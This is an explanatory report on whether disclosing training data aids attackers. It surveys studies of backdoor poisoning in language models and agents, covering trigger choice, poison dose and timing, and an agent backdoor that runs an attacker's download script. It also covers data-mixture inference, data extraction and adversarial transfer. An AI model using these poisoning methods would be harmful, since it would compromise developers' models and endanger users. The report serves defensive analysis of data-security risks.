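The model needed more poisoned examples to learn the backdoor when half of a batch was poisoned than when a tenth was. The team suspect that a model has to adjust to the poison in a certain number of separate steps. If so, an attacker who managed to group all their poisoned documents together would waste some of them.

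Timing mattered more in fine-tuning. When the team put all the poisoned examples at the beginning, the clean examples that followed removed most of the backdoor. When the poisoned examples came at the end, 100 were enough with a constant learning rate, but the attack mostly failed when the learning rate fell during training. Spreading the examples evenly worked best. Developers usually shuffle their data, so an attacker who knows nothing about the order still gets the arrangement that worked best in these tests.

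### Getting documents into the corpus

Anthropic argues in its announcement that the result is less useful to attackers than it looks, because getting text they control into the training data at all is harder than producing enough documents. It adds that an attacker who could guarantee the inclusion of one page could make that page longer. The experiments didn't test whether one very long page works as well as 250 short ones, and the results on concentrated poison are a reason to doubt it.

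If Anthropic is right that an attacker's main difficulty is getting text into the corpus, disclosure helps mostly by showing where to plant it, as a list of web addresses can. A description of the corpus's size or proportions would help much less. Getting in is also easier when an attacker needs only a few hundred documents, because a low success rate per attempt is then tolerable.

Publishing the study could encourage people to try the attack, but the team decided that the benefits were greater. They reasoned that a warning is more useful to defenders, because an attacker has to commit to the poison first and the defender can inspect the data and the model afterwards. A developer that expected poison to make up 0.1% of its corpus might not look for 250 documents. The team also pointed out that they hadn't shown an attack that lasts through realistic safety training, and they didn't release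 code or data that might help an attacker. Their conclusion about the benefits is a judgement rather than a measurement, and Anthropic has an interest in both sides of it, as a potential victim of poisoning and as a developer with its own training data.

### Whether the poison survives later training

Fine-tuning could erase a backdoor planted in pretraining before anyone uses the finished model.

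*Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* was the first study to poison pretraining data and then test the finished chatbot. In 2024, Yiming Zhang, Javier Rando and colleagues trained models with between 604 million and 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens from Dolma, the public corpus behind the first OLMo models. They poisoned 0.1% of the data, or 100 million tokens, and tested four attacks separately. Three used a trigger meant to make the model write gibberish, repeat its private instructions or answer harmful requests. The fourth had no trigger and was meant to make the model prefer one product to another or believe a false claim, such as that California is larger than Texas.

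The team then fine-tuned every model on clean examples of helpful and safe answers, and on pairs of better and worse answers. Three of the four attacks survived this training, and some models still wrote gibberish for every prompt that contained the trigger. The exception was the attack on safety, as the poisoned models gave no more harmful answers than clean ones. The trigger still changed their behaviour, often making them incoherent. The team thought the models might have been too weak to learn the intended pattern.

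They also tried smaller doses, but only for the gibberish attack. It clearly survived at 0.001% of the corpus (1 million tokens), but not at 0.0001% (100,000 tokens). Souly and colleagues later found a similar threshold, between 168,000 tokens (100 documents) and 420,000 tokens, although they measured success before any safety training.

Zhang, Rando and colleagues assumed an attacker who knew nothing about the model's design or its later training and couldn't choose where the poison fell in the corpus. Because the attacks targeted conversation, the researchers wrote the poison as chat transcripts. They used the formats of five other models but not the one their own models would use. They didn't use the clean data to write the poison.

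The team did use published information about the corpus to argue that an attacker could realistically poison 0.1% of it. Wikipedia made up 4.3% of OLMo's training data, and Carlini and colleagues thought an attacker could alter 6.5% of Wikipedia, which would give the attacker control of about 0.27% of the training data. Nobody could make that estimate for a developer that kept its data mixture secret. But an attacker who needs only a few hundred documents doesn't need the estimate, because a tiny fraction of Wikipedia would be enough.

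Other tests suggest that later training often removes a backdoor. Souly and colleagues took models that switched to German after the trigger and trained them to answer German questions in English. About 100 such examples brought the backdoor's success rate on GPT-3.5 Turbo below 30%, and similar training brought it almost to zero on Pythia. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026), a backdoor planted in 2% of the fine-tuning examples worked more than 90% of the time, but later training on clean pairs of better and worse answers deactivated it.

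Graf and colleagues estimated how often poisoned comments reach a corpus and also trained models on such comments. The comments favoured one company over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus. After fine-tuning on clean instructions, a model with 65 million parameters kept about 40% of the bias from pretraining, while one with 709 million kept less than 15%. This suggests that larger models are harder to poison lastingly.

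Attackers can also target fine-tuning data, and they don't always need to put anything harmful in it. *The 'Sure' Trap* (2025) describes a backdoor in which the answer in each poisoned example is only a word of agreement such as "Sure", so someone checking the answers for dangerous content would find none. A few such examples can make the fine-tuned model answer harmful requests.

### Poisoning an agent

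The strongest evidence that a harmful backdoor can last comes from *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, October 2026), a study of agents, which are models that carry out tasks by running commands on a user's computer. The backdoor made the agent download a script from the attacker's website and run it. The attacker could change that script at any time, so one fixed command would give lasting control over what happened on the machine.

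The team pretrained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of web text from FineWeb, of which up to 0.1% was poison. They then trained the models further on clean examples and clean pairs of answers, and by trial and error on command-line tasks. The attacker knew nothing about the mixture of clean data, the model's design, the training settings or the format of the finished agent's conversations. The team assumed only that the poison entered the corpus at random positions.

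The researchers tried two triggers. One was a string of rare punctuation marks, which an attacker would have to place where the agent would read it. The other was any file path containing the word "anthropic", which could appear on a victim's computer without the attacker doing anything. With the file path, the largest model produced the malicious command in 50.9% of single attempts. Over 32 attempts per request, it produced the command at least once for 92.7% of requests with the file path and 10.5% with the punctuation string.

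Part of that gap may come from the test requests rather than the file paths themselves. The requests with file paths were setup tasks, and the example in the paper asks the agent to use a remote setup script, so downloading and running something fitted the request. For the requests with the rare string, Hu and colleagues had removed tasks that involved downloading or installing. The poison certainly caused the models to produce the attacker's command, because unpoisoned models never did so for either set of requests.

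The attack's success depended heavily on how the team wrote the poison. The attack succeeded on only 3.2% of the file-path requests when the poison consisted of sample conversations in which an agent obeyed the trigger. It succeeded on 92.7% when the team used ordinary technical documents, such as notes on software changes, that stated the rule as a fact. They generated these documents with a language model, which varied the topic and style, and they did not need to know the corpus. This change of method helped the attacker far more than seeing the data helped the best-informed attackers in the experiments on classifiers.

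Success with the file path rose from 13.1% for the smallest model to 51.9% for the middle one and 92.7% for the largest, the opposite of what Graf and colleagues found. The two teams planted different things, a command and a mild preference, and fine-tuned their models differently, so neither result shows what would happen in a model of commercial size. Hu and colleagues trained all three models on the same amount of text, so their results don't test whether a constant number of documents is enough as the corpus grows.

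Smaller doses were much less effective. In a single training run with 2,500 poisoned documents, ten times as many as Souly and colleagues needed, the rare string worked on 1.4% of requests. Those documents were short and totaled about 500,000 tokens, slightly more than the 420,000 that reliably produced gibberish.

| Study | Hidden behaviour | Poisoned tokens | Corpus, in tokens | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
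| Souly and colleagues | Gibberish | 168,000 | 12–260 billion | Failed |
| Souly and colleagues | Gibberish | 420,000 | 12–260 billion | Worked at every size, before safety training |
| Zhang, Rando and colleagues | Gibberish | 1 million | 100 billion | Worked after safety training |
| Zhang, Rando and colleagues | Harmful answers | 100 million | 100 billion | No measurable effect after safety training |
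| Hu and colleagues | Malicious command, rare string | 500,000 | 100 billion | 1.4% of requests after all later training |
| Hu and colleagues | Malicious command, rare string | 100 million | 100 billion | 10.5% of requests |
| Hu and colleagues | Malicious command, file path | 100 million | 100 billion | 92.7% of requests |

The figure of 250 poisoned documents applies to a simple behaviour measured before safety training, and a useful attack on a finished product may need far more. Hu and colleagues describe the earlier study as showing that poisoned behaviour survives safety training, but Souly and colleagues reported that their own pretraining attacks did not survive it.

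The range of corpus sizes is also limited. The 6 trillion tokens used to pretrain Olmo 3 are about 23 times the largest corpus in the study by Souly and colleagues, and Anthropic says it is unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models. The three studies in the table aren't fully independent. Javier Rando and Nicholas Carlini worked on all of them, so a replication by an unconnected team would be valuable.

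### How much more could an informed attacker do?

None of these teams varied what the attacker knew about the corpus. They gave the attacker almost no information and measured how well the attack worked. Their results show that an attacker can succeed without knowing the corpus, but not how much better they would do if they knew it.

The success rates limit how much knowing the corpus could help. An attack that already works on 92.7% of requests can improve by a factor of at most 1.08 ($1/0.927$). For the rare string, the maximum factor is about 9.5 at the full dose and about 70 with 2,500 documents. Knowing the corpus could therefore make a large difference to the weaker attacks, which an outsider with few documents would have to rely on.

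Knowing the corpus might help an attacker in several ways. An attacker planting a false fact could count how often the corpus states the true one, and choose a subject it rarely covers. An attacker who knew that a developer trains on its best material last could target that final stage, because less clean text would follow the poison. Hu and colleagues note that nobody knows how poison fares when developers add such a stage. An attacker might also compute the poison instead of writing it. Souly and colleagues cite work by Bouaziz and colleagues, who optimised their poison so that a model learned a secret response without the prompt or the answer appearing in its training data. Attacks of that kind may depend more on how closely the attacker's model matches the victim's than on knowledge of the corpus.

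Researchers could measure much of this without a full pretraining run. Pythia's makers released the code and saved models needed to reproduce its training exactly. A team could resume training from one of those saved models with two equal-sized sets of poisoned examples, one written with access to the corpus and one without. If both sets worked equally well, the case for hiding the data mixture would be much weaker, at least for handwritten backdoors.

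## Can attackers manage without disclosure?

Keeping training data secret protects a developer only from attackers who need to know what is in it and can't find out another way. Outsiders can often estimate the rough make-up of an undisclosed corpus, but identifying individual pages in it is much harder. An attacker who can plant only a few documents would most want to know which pages are included. The best-known campaigns to influence models through their data don't appear to have relied on either kind of knowledge.

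### Logs, deals and lawsuits

Anyone who runs a website can see which crawlers visit it, because most crawlers send a name with each request and the server records the name, the time and the page requested. OpenAI's crawler for training material, for example, uses the name GPTBot. So an attacker who controls a site can learn that a developer has copied a page, and how often the crawler comes back. The logs don't show whether the developer kept the page after filtering. They also don't identify crawlers that send a false name, or developers that get their web pages from someone else's archive. If that archive is Common Crawl, which supplied most of Olmo 3's web data, an attacker can search a public index for the page.

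Developers often announce their data suppliers. In 2024, Google and OpenAI each announced an agreement with Reddit, a discussion site where almost anyone can post. An attacker can learn from such an announcement where to post, but not which posts the company selects, or whether it uses them to train a model or only to look up recent discussions.

Lawsuits can expose sources that a company never meant to disclose. In 2025, court records in American copyright cases showed that Meta and Anthropic had downloaded books from LibGen, an online library of pirated works. This evidence tends to come out long after the developer collected the data, and it mainly concerns the works of people who sue, so it reveals little about ordinary web pages.

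### Estimating the mix of data

Outsiders can use a model's tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, to estimate the proportions of different kinds of text in the training data. Many developers publish the tokenizer even when they keep the model private, because customers pay by the token and want to predict their costs.

Most developers build their tokenizers with byte-pair encoding. This method starts from single bytes, which are roughly characters, and counts every adjacent pair in a large sample of text. It merges the most frequent pair into a new token, counts again, and repeats this tens of thousands of times. The order of the merges therefore depends on what was common in the sample. In the tokenizer for OpenAI's GPT-4o, the 52nd merge joined a semicolon to a line break, which suggests that the sample contained a lot of computer code.

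Hayase, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Data Mixture Inference*, worked out how to turn the whole list of merges into an estimate. Let $\alpha_i$ be the unknown share of category $i$, such as French or code. Using their own sample of each category, they count how often each pair $p$ occurs after the earlier merges, and call this $c_{i,p}$. If the tokenizer's next merge was the pair $m$, then $m$ must have been at least as frequent in the mix as any other pair:

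$$\sum_i \alpha_i \, c_{i,m} \;\ge\; \sum_i \alpha_i \, c_{i,p} \qquad \text{for every other pair } p.$$

An invented example shows how this limits the shares. Suppose that 1,000 characters of English contain "th" 30 times and a double space 5 times, while 1,000 characters of code contain "th" 10 times and a double space 40 times. If the first merge was the double space, the share of code $a$ has to satisfy

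$$5(1-a) + 40a \;\ge\; 30(1-a) + 10a, \qquad \text{so} \qquad a \ge \frac{25}{55} \approx 0.45.$$

Each later merge adds more limits, and thousands of them together leave only a narrow range of possible shares. The outsider's samples differ a little from the developer's text, so some limits contradict one another, and the method selects the shares that break them least.

Hayase and colleagues tested this on tokenizers they had trained on known mixtures. Converted from the paper's logarithmic scale, the typical error for a mix of five languages was about 0.02 percentage points, compared with about 20 points for random guessing. Kinds of English are harder to separate than languages, and the typical error was about 1.4 points for a mix of web pages, books, Wikipedia, academic papers and code.

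They then estimated that 63% of the text used to build GPT-3.5's tokenizer was code, and that 39% of the text used for GPT-4o's was in languages other than English. Nobody outside OpenAI can check those figures. When the team could compare their estimates with a developer's own account, the two sometimes disagreed. They estimated that the text used to build the tokenizer for Meta's first LLaMA model was 23% books and 11% web pages, but Meta had reported 4.5% books and 82% web pages for the model's training data. Hayase and colleagues suspect that Meta built the tokenizer from a different mix of text. The method is also less accurate when the outsider's samples are a different kind of text from what the tokenizer was built on. For mixes of ten languages, using Wikipedia text to analyse tokenizers built from general web pages raised the typical error from about 0.015 to 1.7 percentage points.

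A second approach needs only text that the model writes. In *LLMSurgeon*, Luo, Cui and colleagues (2026) gave models neutral prompts, used a classifier to sort the resulting text into categories, and corrected the totals for the classifier's usual mistakes. They scored each estimate by its overlap with the true mix of training data, where 100% is a perfect match. With six broad categories, the overlap was 94–95% for three models and 79% for a fourth. It fell to 62–66% with 17 categories and to 30% with 87 programming languages.

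These scores overstate how well the method works, because most corpora consist mainly of web pages. For Olmo 3, the overlap was 86.4%. The method estimated the share of web pages closely, at 75.4% against a true 76.9%, but it put Wikipedia at 8.3% when the true share was 0.04%, and books at 3.4% when the true share was 12.6%. Going by the true shares that Luo and colleagues list for both models, someone who assumed that Olmo 3 had the same mix as the first OLMo would have scored 87.6%, so the old published recipe was at least as good a guide as the new model's output.

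Luo and colleagues also found that the method can't separate sources that resemble each other. When they treated Common Crawl and its filtered version, C4, as separate categories, the overlap for a LLaMA model fell from 95% to 42%. They warn that the training that turns a model into a chatbot may distort the estimates, and that the method can find only categories its user lists beforehand.

When a developer publishes a model's weights from both before and after fine-tuning, outsiders can also study the difference. *WARP* (Huang, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) estimated each category's share of the fine-tuning data by measuring how strongly examples from that category would have pushed the weights in the direction they actually moved. For BERT, the average error was as low as 4.6 percentage points per category, and for GPT-2, a small model from 2019, it was 10.4. Assuming equal shares gave an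 error of 15.4. The conditions were favourable because the examples came from the same datasets as the fine-tuning data.

An attacker can therefore often reconstruct something like a summary by category, so withholding one gives a developer little protection. But an attacker who learns that a corpus is 77% web pages can't tell from that which sites to post on, or when.

### Getting a model to repeat its data

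Models memorise some of their training text, and an attacker can make them repeat it without knowing what the data contained. In *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023) first tried this on nine open models, whose published training data let them check the results. They prompted each model with random five-token snippets from Wikipedia and had it generate a billion tokens. Between 0.16% and 1.4% of the output was passages of at least 50 tokens copied exactly from the training data.

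ChatGPT, then based on GPT-3.5 Turbo, seemed to have memorised almost nothing. But Nasr and colleagues found that some odd requests, such as asking it to repeat one word forever, made it abandon its usual style and produce training text 150 times as often. They recovered more than 10,000 passages for $200 in fees. The same trick didn't work on the other commercial models they tried. They gave OpenAI 90 days to fix the flaw before publishing.

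Later models have also repeated long passages. *Extracting books from production language models* (2026) reports that Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro reproduced near-exact passages of up to 9,070 words from the first Harry Potter novel, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet up to 6,658 words and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 up to 821.

Extraction can expose private information, but it is a poor way to map a corpus for poisoning. Nasr and colleagues could confirm that ChatGPT's output came from its training data only by finding the same text in nine terabytes of public web datasets. If the model had repeated a private document, they could not have told whether the text was memorised or made up. Models also memorise repeated text most readily, so extracted passages are a skewed sample of the corpus. Nor can an attacker tell from a passage where the developer found it. If a famous speech appears on a thousand websites,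 extracting it doesn't reveal which of them the crawler visited.

### Testing whether a model has seen a page

Membership inference tests whether a text the attacker already has was in the model's training data. The simplest version measures how well the model predicts the text, since models tend to be better at predicting text they were trained on. Other versions adjust for how easy the text is to predict anyway, for example by comparing the model's score with how far a standard program can compress the text.

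Researchers usually report AUC, the chance that the test ranks a random text from the training data above a random text from outside it. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024), in *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, tried five methods on the Pythia models. After removing duplicates from the training data, they got AUCs below 0.6 for every kind of text except code from GitHub, where the best result was 0.72. They suggest that any one document leaves little trace in a large model because the model is usually trained on it only once, among billions of others. Training text also overlaps with other text. In Wikipedia articles outside the training set, an average of 32.5% of seven-word sequences also appeared somewhere in the training set.

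Earlier studies had reported much better results. Duan and colleagues attribute these to the comparison texts, which were often newer than the training data. A test could then succeed by telling old articles from new ones.

Newer methods have improved on this only modestly. *OLMo-Detect* compared 18 methods on the OLMo 2 models, using texts matched for age, quality and vocabulary. The best averaged an AUC of 0.68, and the leading method that needs no labelled examples reached only 0.59 on pretraining data. Curated mathematics problems were the easiest to detect. *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* (Hayes and Shumailov, 2025) used a stronger approach that needs far more compute because it trains many comparison models, but its AUC was still below 0.7 in practical settings.

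A test at that level would be almost useless for choosing which pages to target. Suppose an attacker checks 10,000 pages, of which 100 are in the corpus. A test with an AUC of about 0.68 might flag 27% of the pages in the corpus and 10% of the others. That would be 27 pages in the corpus and 990 outside it, so fewer than 3% of the flagged pages would be worth targeting.

Testing many documents together works better. Puerto, Gubri and colleagues (2024) found in *Scaling Up Membership Inference* that the method can succeed for a whole collection when it combines weak signals from individual paragraphs. An attacker could test a thousand pages from one website this way to learn whether the developer used the site. That would be nearly as useful as finding the site on a published list of domains.

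But the attacker would need comparison pages that the model hadn't seen and that closely resembled the site's own. In *OLMo-Detect*, mismatched comparison texts shifted the AUC by up to 0.42. Most of the methods also require the probabilities the model assigns to each token, which many commercial services don't provide. Developers who release their weights are more exposed, whatever they publish about the data.

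### Finding a substitute from the weights

An attacker who wants to compute poison may not need the real training data, because several of the experiments on classifiers worked nearly as well with similar data. Published weights can help an attacker choose that similar data. Morris, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Approximating Language Model Training Data from Weights*, start with a large collection of public text and a model's weights before and after fine-tuning. They label each text with the fine-tuned model and calculate how training on that text would change the original model. They then pick texts that would together move the original weights towards the fine-tuned ones.

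In one test, GPT-2 was fine-tuned on the hidden data to sort news stories into four topics. A model trained on 1,000 random Wikipedia passages, labelled by the fine-tuned GPT-2, sorted 65.6% of stories correctly. With 1,000 passages chosen by the new method, it reached 80.1%, and with the hidden data itself, 88.3%. The method did less well at judging film reviews, where the three figures were 55.2%, 63.8% and 80.9%.

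The selected passages performed similarly to the real data without resembling it closely. Their distance from the real data was 1.07, compared with 1.11 for random passages, on a measure where 0 means identical. The method does sometimes find real examples when the public texts it searches include the hidden data, and its results improve as the proportion of real examples rises.

A working substitute for the training data might be enough for an attacker. Morris and colleagues didn't use theirs to compute poison, so nobody knows how well such an attack would work. Their method also applies only to fine-tuning, which used about 10,000 examples in these tests. It requires the model's weights from before and after fine-tuning, so it doesn't work against a company that keeps its weights private.

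### The Pravda network and live search

People who have tried to influence models in practice have mostly skipped this detective work. The largest known campaign is the Pravda network, a group of pro-Russian websites that the French government agency VIGINUM exposed in February 2024. According to the investigations summarised in *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), a paper on a multilingual model, the network had more than 190 sites in many languages and published over 3.6 million articles in 2024, or almost 10,000 a day. Investigators concluded that its main aim was probably to fill the training data of language models, since it made little effort to attract human readers. They called the tactic "LLM grooming".

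Attackers who publish at that volume can manage without a source list. Nothing in these accounts suggests that the network chose its sites or topics from a developer's disclosures. Hershkovitz (2026) adds in *Data Poisoning Primer*, a memorandum for an Israeli security institute, that the network's material reached several language editions of Wikipedia, which is an obvious target even without disclosure.

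In 2025, NewsGuard, which rates the reliability of news sites, asked ten leading chatbots about false claims the network had spread. The chatbots repeated the claims in about a third of their answers. Many reports cited this as proof that the network had corrupted the models.

A chatbot that repeats a false claim may have found it by searching the web while writing the answer, rather than learned it from its training data. If it cites an article published last week, the article came from a search, because it is too recent for the model to have been trained on it. According to *What You See Is Not What AI Gets* (2026), a later study by Alyukov and colleagues found limited evidence of deliberate manipulation and attributed chatbots' citations of such sites mainly to gaps in the available information, which researchers call data voids. When few reliable outlets have written about an obscure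 rumour, a search may return only the Pravda network's version.

An attacker who targets live search gains nothing from a list of training sources, so keeping the corpus secret does not stop them. They need to know what the search engine will return, and they can find out within minutes by asking the chatbot. They can then adjust the article and try again.

The network could also have affected training. If a crawler had collected all 3.6 million articles, they would make up about 0.04% of a collection the size of Olmo 3's 9.7 billion web pages. That isn't far below the 0.1% of tokens that made models favor false claims in the 2024 experiments by Zhang, Rando and colleagues. But removing duplicates would probably reduce the network's share, and genuine articles on the same subjects could offset some of the false ones' effect.

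A researcher could separate the two effects by questioning a model with its search function turned off, then comparing it with a second model trained on the same data without the network's articles. Only the developer, or someone with the full corpus and a great deal of computing power, could make that comparison. TildeOpen's developers removed the network's sites before training, and they believe no developer had previously filtered out state propaganda in this way. If they are right, some older models learned from whatever crawlers had collected.

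### Poison as a protest

TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini*, published in August 2026, describes a growing online campaign to make AI models less useful by feeding them bad material. Poison Fountain, the service that generates flawed text and code for crawlers, is part of this movement. Like the tarpit operators, the movement's supporters don't need a developer's source list.

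Public poisoning campaigns seem to have achieved very little so far, and Zhang, Jiang and colleagues found hardly any Poison Fountain pages in public web data. How much poison degrades a model's general performance depends on its share of the corpus, and 0.1% of Olmo 3's web collection would be nearly ten million pages. A campaign that recruits supporters in public also shows developers which addresses to block. An attacker who wanted a single backdoor would need far fewer pages, but would have no reason to advertise them.

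Artists have a tool with a narrower purpose called Nightshade, which researchers at the University of Chicago released in January 2024. It makes small changes to a picture so that an image generator trained on it learns the wrong thing. A model trained on altered pictures of dogs, which still look like dogs to people, might draw something more like a cat when asked for a dog. In the researchers' tests, fewer than 100 altered pictures could spoil what the image generator Stable Diffusion XL drew for one chosen prompt. This is a clean-label attack because the captions stay correct.

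Nightshade computes its changes to a picture with a publicly available image model. It doesn't need the victim's training data, and the artist posts the altered picture online as usual. Disclosure may have played an indirect part, because artists had been able to search LAION-5B's public list for their own work, and some learned from it that developers were using their pictures. There appears to be no public evidence that Nightshade has damaged a commercial image generator.

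### Why the record is weak

Hershkovitz lists four prominent real-world cases of data poisoning, but few of them were actual attacks on training data. Microsoft's chatbot Tay began posting offensive messages in 2016 after users deliberately fed it such material in conversation. Those users could see what Tay was learning from because they supplied it. Two other cases, the work on Wikipedia and LAION by Carlini and colleagues and one concerning doses of the blood thinner warfarin, were research studies. The fourth is the Pravda network, whose effect on training remains unproven.

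Few cases are known, but other attacks may have succeeded undetected. A backdoor does nothing until someone uses the trigger, and a model poisoned to slightly favour one company looks much like a model that learned the same opinion from ordinary reviews. Hershkovitz judges that existing detection methods are weak for the size of the problem. Outsiders can search Common Crawl or FineWeb for suspicious pages, but they can't search a private corpus, and a company that found poison in its own data would have commercial reasons to keep quiet.

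The known cases are also unlikely to be typical. Investigators noticed the Pravda network because it published millions of articles, and the protest movement publicizes its own efforts. Someone who used a published source list to choose a few dozen pages would attract much less attention. The known cases show that people attempt such attacks without disclosed training data, but we can't tell from them how often disclosure has helped more careful attackers.

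Attackers who manage without disclosure today also benefit from what developers published in the past. Outsiders know that Common Crawl and Wikipedia are in most corpora partly because OpenAI, Meta and others used to list their sources. Researchers could test methods for estimating an undisclosed data mix only because some developers had released the actual proportions. If every developer stopped publishing, that knowledge would slowly go out of date. A company that stops publishing while others continue gets less protection, because attackers can assume its data resembles the other companies' data.

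## Which other attacks does knowledge of the training data help?

Instead of corrupting a model's training data, an attacker who reads about it might search it for passwords, use it to work out which inputs fool the finished model, or try to learn whose records are in it. Disclosure helps them less if the data was already public or if similar data would work as well.

### Passwords and private information

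Website owners sometimes publish passwords and API keys by mistake. A program sends an API key to an online service to identify an account, so anyone who copies the key may be able to use the account. *Research finds 12,000 ‘Live’ API Keys and Passwords in DeepSeek's Training Data* (Leon, 2025) describes how the firm Truffle Security searched for such credentials in Common Crawl's December 2024 archive of 2.67 billion web pages.

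The firm used its own scanner, which finds strings that look like credentials and tries each one on the service it belongs to. It found 11,908 that worked. They appeared on 2.76 million pages, about 0.1% of the archive, because many sites shared the same key. One key appeared 57,029 times. Nearly 1,500 keys belonged to customers of Mailchimp, a bulk email service, and Leon warns that attackers could use the keys to steal data or send fraudulent messages.

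The title overstates what the search found. Truffle Security had no access to DeepSeek's own corpus, so it searched a public archive that DeepSeek and many other developers use. It didn't test whether the pages with keys would have passed a developer's filters. Many of the keys were in the code behind a page, much of which developers usually remove when they extract the text. A released text corpus would therefore probably contain fewer working keys than the archive.

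All of these credentials were on the public web before anyone trained a model on them. An attacker could search for them in Common Crawl, or on the websites themselves, without knowing which developers train on that data. Disclosing that a model was trained on Common Crawl therefore gives the attacker almost no extra help.

A released corpus can still prolong the harm, because it may keep a copy of a page after the owner has deleted it. Companies can cancel leaked keys, and Truffle Security helped the most affected services cancel or replace several thousand, but there is no such remedy for a leaked home address or medical history. A list of web addresses is less of a problem, since its links stop working once the pages are removed, but it can direct people to harmful material that is still online, such as the illegal images that researchers found in LAION-5B.

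The risk is much greater for data that was never public, such as hospital records or customers' emails. If a developer released those files in full, an attacker could read the secrets directly. An attacker who had only the documentation would learn just that the model was trained on such records. That might persuade them to try extracting the records from the model, but they would still have to find a way to do it.

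### Inputs that fool the finished model

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly to make a model misread it. The attack doesn't involve changing the training data. For example, someone who wants to spread a faked photograph might change its pixels by amounts too small to see, so that a program for detecting fakes classifies it as real.

With a copy of the model, the attacker can calculate which small change to the input increases the model's error fastest. This direction is the gradient of the model's loss with respect to the input, written $g$. Without a copy, the attacker trains a surrogate model and uses its gradient, $\hat{g}$, instead. *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* works out how much of the effect survives. If the attacker makes a small change of size $\varepsilon$ in the surrogate's direction, the victim's loss rises by approximately

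$$\varepsilon \, \frac{\hat{g}^{\top} g}{\|\hat{g}\|} = \varepsilon \, \|g\| \cos\alpha,$$

where $\alpha$ is the angle between the two gradients. Using the victim's own gradient would raise it by $\varepsilon \|g\|$, so the surrogate achieves a share $\cos\alpha$ of the full effect. At an angle of 60 degrees, that share is half. Models trained on the same or similar data tend to rely on the same features of an input, which brings their gradients closer together.

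Data similar to a model's training data can be enough for an attacker to fool it. In one of the paper's tests, the victim's model learned to tell handwritten eights from nines using 5,900 examples, and the attacker's surrogate learned from 5,900 different ones. When the attacker had only a fifth as many, simple surrogates still produced inputs that fooled the victim's model about as often. The team found much the same with a detector of malicious Android apps. The attacker never had the victim's own examples, so these tests don't show how much more those would have helped.

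In *Adversarial Transfer Attacks With Unknown Data and Class Overlap* (2021), Richards, Nguyen and colleagues trained pairs of image classifiers that shared between 0% and 100% of their training pictures. They kept the total number of pictures constant and also varied how many categories the two models had in common. On CIFAR-100 and Mini-ImageNet, which have 100 categories each, attacks generally worked better when the models shared more pictures, with correlations of 0.81 and 0.82. The correlation was only 0.32 on Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing pictures. On CIFAR-10 it was −0.43, so attacks tended to work less well when the models shared more pictures. Richards and colleagues couldn't explain the difference. These correlations measure how consistently success rises with overlap, not by how much.

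Results varied more from run to run when the models shared few categories. That could deter an attacker who has only one chance, for example because the system raises an alarm after a failed attempt. The team largely removed this variation by making the attack ignore a random selection of the surrogate's categories at each step. With this change, success on the two larger collections rose steadily with the share of pictures the models had in common and hardly depended on the number of shared categories. An attacker could then estimate their minimum chance of success from a surrogate that shared no pictures with the victim.

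Jalwana, Akhtar and colleagues (2025) say in *On Transfer-based Universal Attacks in Pure Black-box Setting* that most earlier studies called their attacks black-box even though they gave the attacker the victim's dataset. To test a less informed attacker, they collected about two million pictures from Flickr and Google and trained surrogate models on up to 25 categories of them. They used these to attack public models trained on ImageNet, a standard collection with 1,000 categories. They then repeated the attacks with surrogates also trained on ImageNet.

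| Surrogate models combined | Drop in victim's accuracy, collected pictures | Drop in victim's accuracy, ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Three designs | 53.9% | 57.8% |
| Four, including two VGG networks | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Four, including two ResNet networks | 58.1% | 71.9% |

The gap of 4 to 14 points probably overstates how much the pictures themselves helped. The ImageNet surrogates also covered all 1,000 categories, and the number of categories had its own effect. With three designs trained on collected pictures, the drop grew from 33.6% with two categories to 53.9% with the largest set. A developer reveals its categories when it documents a classifier, so an attacker could get part of this advantage without the data. But the attackers' collected pictures were a good substitute for the training data, because ImageNet's pictures also came from the web.

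The newest of these studies separates the effect of training data from other similarities between models. In *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?*, Mamede, Neto and Sequeira (2026) trained 60 detectors to recognise faked faces, one for each combination of six network designs, two kinds of pretraining and five selections of fakes for training. They used two attack methods to alter 2,000 fakes to fool each detector, then tested the altered images on all the other detectors.

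Sharing training data can help one attack much more than another. With the other properties held constant, it raised the success rate by 3.2 percentage points for the first method, a standard set of attacks called AutoAttack, and by 19.0 points for the second, which makes changes that survive small rotations and added noise. The average success rate across all pairs of different detectors was 7.2% with AutoAttack and 19.5% with the second method.

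Sharing a network design added 22.3 points with AutoAttack and 13.5 with the second method. Sharing pretraining added 9.4 points with AutoAttack and 21.3 with the second method. Documentation alone could give an attacker the pretraining advantage, because many developers start from a public model or dataset that anyone can download once they know its name.

An attacker with many surrogates needs less of this information. Mamede and colleagues also checked whether at least one altered version of each fake fooled the victim. With all the other detectors as surrogates, this happened for 96.4% of fakes. When they removed every surrogate that had the victim's design or was trained on all of the victim's fake training images, the figure fell to 64.5%, partly because there were fewer surrogates.

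Both figures are upper limits, because a real attacker might not be able to test every version on the victim. The remaining surrogates could also share some of the victim's fake images, and all 60 detectors used images based on the same collection of real footage. Still, the team concluded that hiding a model's design and training data doesn't show that it can withstand these attacks. None of the four studies tested language models, so their figures may not apply to attempts to make a chatbot ignore its safety training.

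### Poisoning that exposes other people's records

An attacker can also poison a model to find out what else is in its training data. *Truth Serum* (Tramèr, Shokri and colleagues, 2022) first demonstrated this with membership inference. The attacker already has a picture and wants to know whether the victim trained on it.

The attacker plants copies of the picture with a wrong label. If the original isn't in the training set, the model learns the wrong label with little to offset it. If the original is there, its correct label partly offsets the poison, and the attacker can see the difference in the model's confidence. Planting correctly labelled copies wouldn't help, because the model would then recognise the picture whether or not the victim had used the original.

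In one example, an unpoisoned model was more than 99.9% confident of the right label for a picture of a ship, whether or not the picture was in its training set. After 16 mislabelled copies were added to the training set, its confidence in the right label was between 0.4% and 28.5% if the original was also there, and no higher than 2.4% if it wasn't. Confidence above 2.4% therefore showed that the original was in the training set.

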